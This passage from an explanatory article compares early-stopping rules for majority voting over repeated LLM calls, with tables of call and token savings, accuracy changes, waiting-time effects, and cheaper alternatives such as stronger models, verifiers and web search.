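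*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) adds information about how concentrated the model's answers usually are, which a user can estimate from earlier questions. The method needs to track only the counts for the leading answer, the runner-up and all other answers combined. With two possible answers, the vote stops when the lead reaches log((1 − δ)/δ)/log(p/(1 − p)), rounded up, where p is the probability of the more likely answer and δ is the accepted error.

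When p is 0.7, keeping the error to 5% requires a lead of four votes, which takes about nine calls on average. When p is 0.59, it requires a lead of nine votes, which takes about 46 calls. A fixed budget of 20 calls is therefore about twice what the first question needs on average and less than half what the second needs.

Li and Li compared rules of this kind with their own. The savings below come from a test of Qwen3-14B, which answered 100 MATH-500 problems with written reasoning and a budget of 32 calls. The figures for changes in the winning answer come from a separate test of Qwen3.5-4B on 1,200 MMLU-Pro questions with a budget of 16 calls.

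| Rule | Calls saved | Output tokens saved | Winners changed, of 1,200 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 45.1% | 41.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 84.5% | 78.4% | 1 | −0.08 points |
| Stop when a whole block of answers agrees | 70.0% | 62.0% | 6 | −0.08 points |
| Bayesian rule of Huang and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 22 | −0.75 points |

The blocks had eight answers in the maths test and four in the other test. No rule changed a winner in the maths test, but most of those votes were nearly unanimous, so this result is little evidence about contested questions. Each rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of calls, mainly because the problems with the longest answers needed more votes to settle.

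A changed winner isn't always a mistake, since a 16-call vote can itself miss the model's most likely answer. But the Bayesian rule's changes lowered accuracy by more than chance would explain. The exact rule or the full vote is worth the extra money for a single important question, while Adaptive-Consistency makes more sense for thousands of routine ones.

Some newer rules come with a formal guarantee on their error, such as the one in *CITE* (2026), which holds no matter when sampling stops. Such guarantees can require many votes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that, at a 5% error level, cannot stop before 53 unanimous answers. With a budget of 20 calls it never stops early, so the paper's experiments used a rule that needs fewer votes but lacks the guarantee. The exact rule can stop a unanimous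 20-call vote after 11 calls because it predicts only which answer would win those 20 calls, not which would win an unlimited vote.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, let the procedure decline to answer when the budget looks too small to identify a winner. On GSM8K, the version they tested used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and declined 18.8% of the questions. On the harder MATH problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it declined about half of the difficult questions. Much of the higher accuracy therefore comes from leaving out questions the model was likely to get wrong. A refusal can still be a useful signal to try a stronger model or ask a person. But the method won't catch a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, because it treats that answer like a correct one.

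### Calls and waiting time

A user who makes 20 calls can send them all at once, because none depends on another's answer, and the check then takes only as long as the slowest call. Stopping early saves money but can take longer, because the user has to look at some answers before requesting more.

In timed runs on MMLU-Pro, Li and Li found that exact stopping cut the waiting time by 26% for one small model and 37% for another when the calls ran one at a time. With four calls at a time, the reductions fell to 14% and 20%. Sending all 16 calls at once was faster than any stopping rule, though it used every call.

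The caching discount also depends on when the calls are sent. Anthropic makes stored text available only after the first response begins, so 20 simultaneous calls would all miss the cache. Sending one call, waiting for its reply to start and then sending the other 19 gets most of the discount but adds a short delay.

### Other ways to spend the money

Twenty votes from Sonnet 5.5 cost as much as five calls to Fable 5.2, and twenty from Haiku 5.5 cost a quarter of one. Whether many cheap votes beat a few expensive ones depends on how far apart the models are. In Nitarach's olympiad experiment, every run had the same graphics processor and five-hour limit:

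| Model | Votes per problem | Average score out of 50 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 28.3 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 31.0 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 26 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |

The larger model did better with three votes than the smaller one with 32, although the three-vote run also used a more elaborate prompt. With 32 votes, the smaller model had less time for each attempt, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. In Bay and Yearick's GSM8K records, one call to Llama-3-70B also beat even a large vote from Llama-3-8B. When a clearly stronger model is affordable, it is usually better to pay for that model before paying for more votes.

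Longer reasoning is another option. At Fable 5.2 prices, one call with 4,000 output tokens costs $0.176, about the same as five calls with 500 each. Althoubi found that reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's votes on MATH-500 by seven points, but the reasoning answers used far more tokens, so this doesn't show whether longer reasoning is better for the same money.

An external check can use less compute than either option and catch errors that voting can't. In the word-sorting experiment, the filter for invalid answers used no extra model calls. On the 384 fresh lists, it corrected 69 shuffled votes and made no correct vote wrong. A short program could also do the arithmetic in the library problem, although someone would still have to turn the sentences into the right equations.

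A good way of choosing between answers could still help when a question has no such simple test. The hosts of the olympiad competition found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than its average score with eight votes. Nitarach suggests using a verifier to recover some of the difference but didn't test one.

For questions of fact, looking up the answer is often the best use of the money. Anthropic charges one cent per web search and estimates that an average web page has 2,500 tokens, which cost two cents to read on Fable 5.2. A call that searches once and reads one page costs about seven cents in total, a tenth of the price of 20 votes. The search could also supply the right name for the question about the bus seat.
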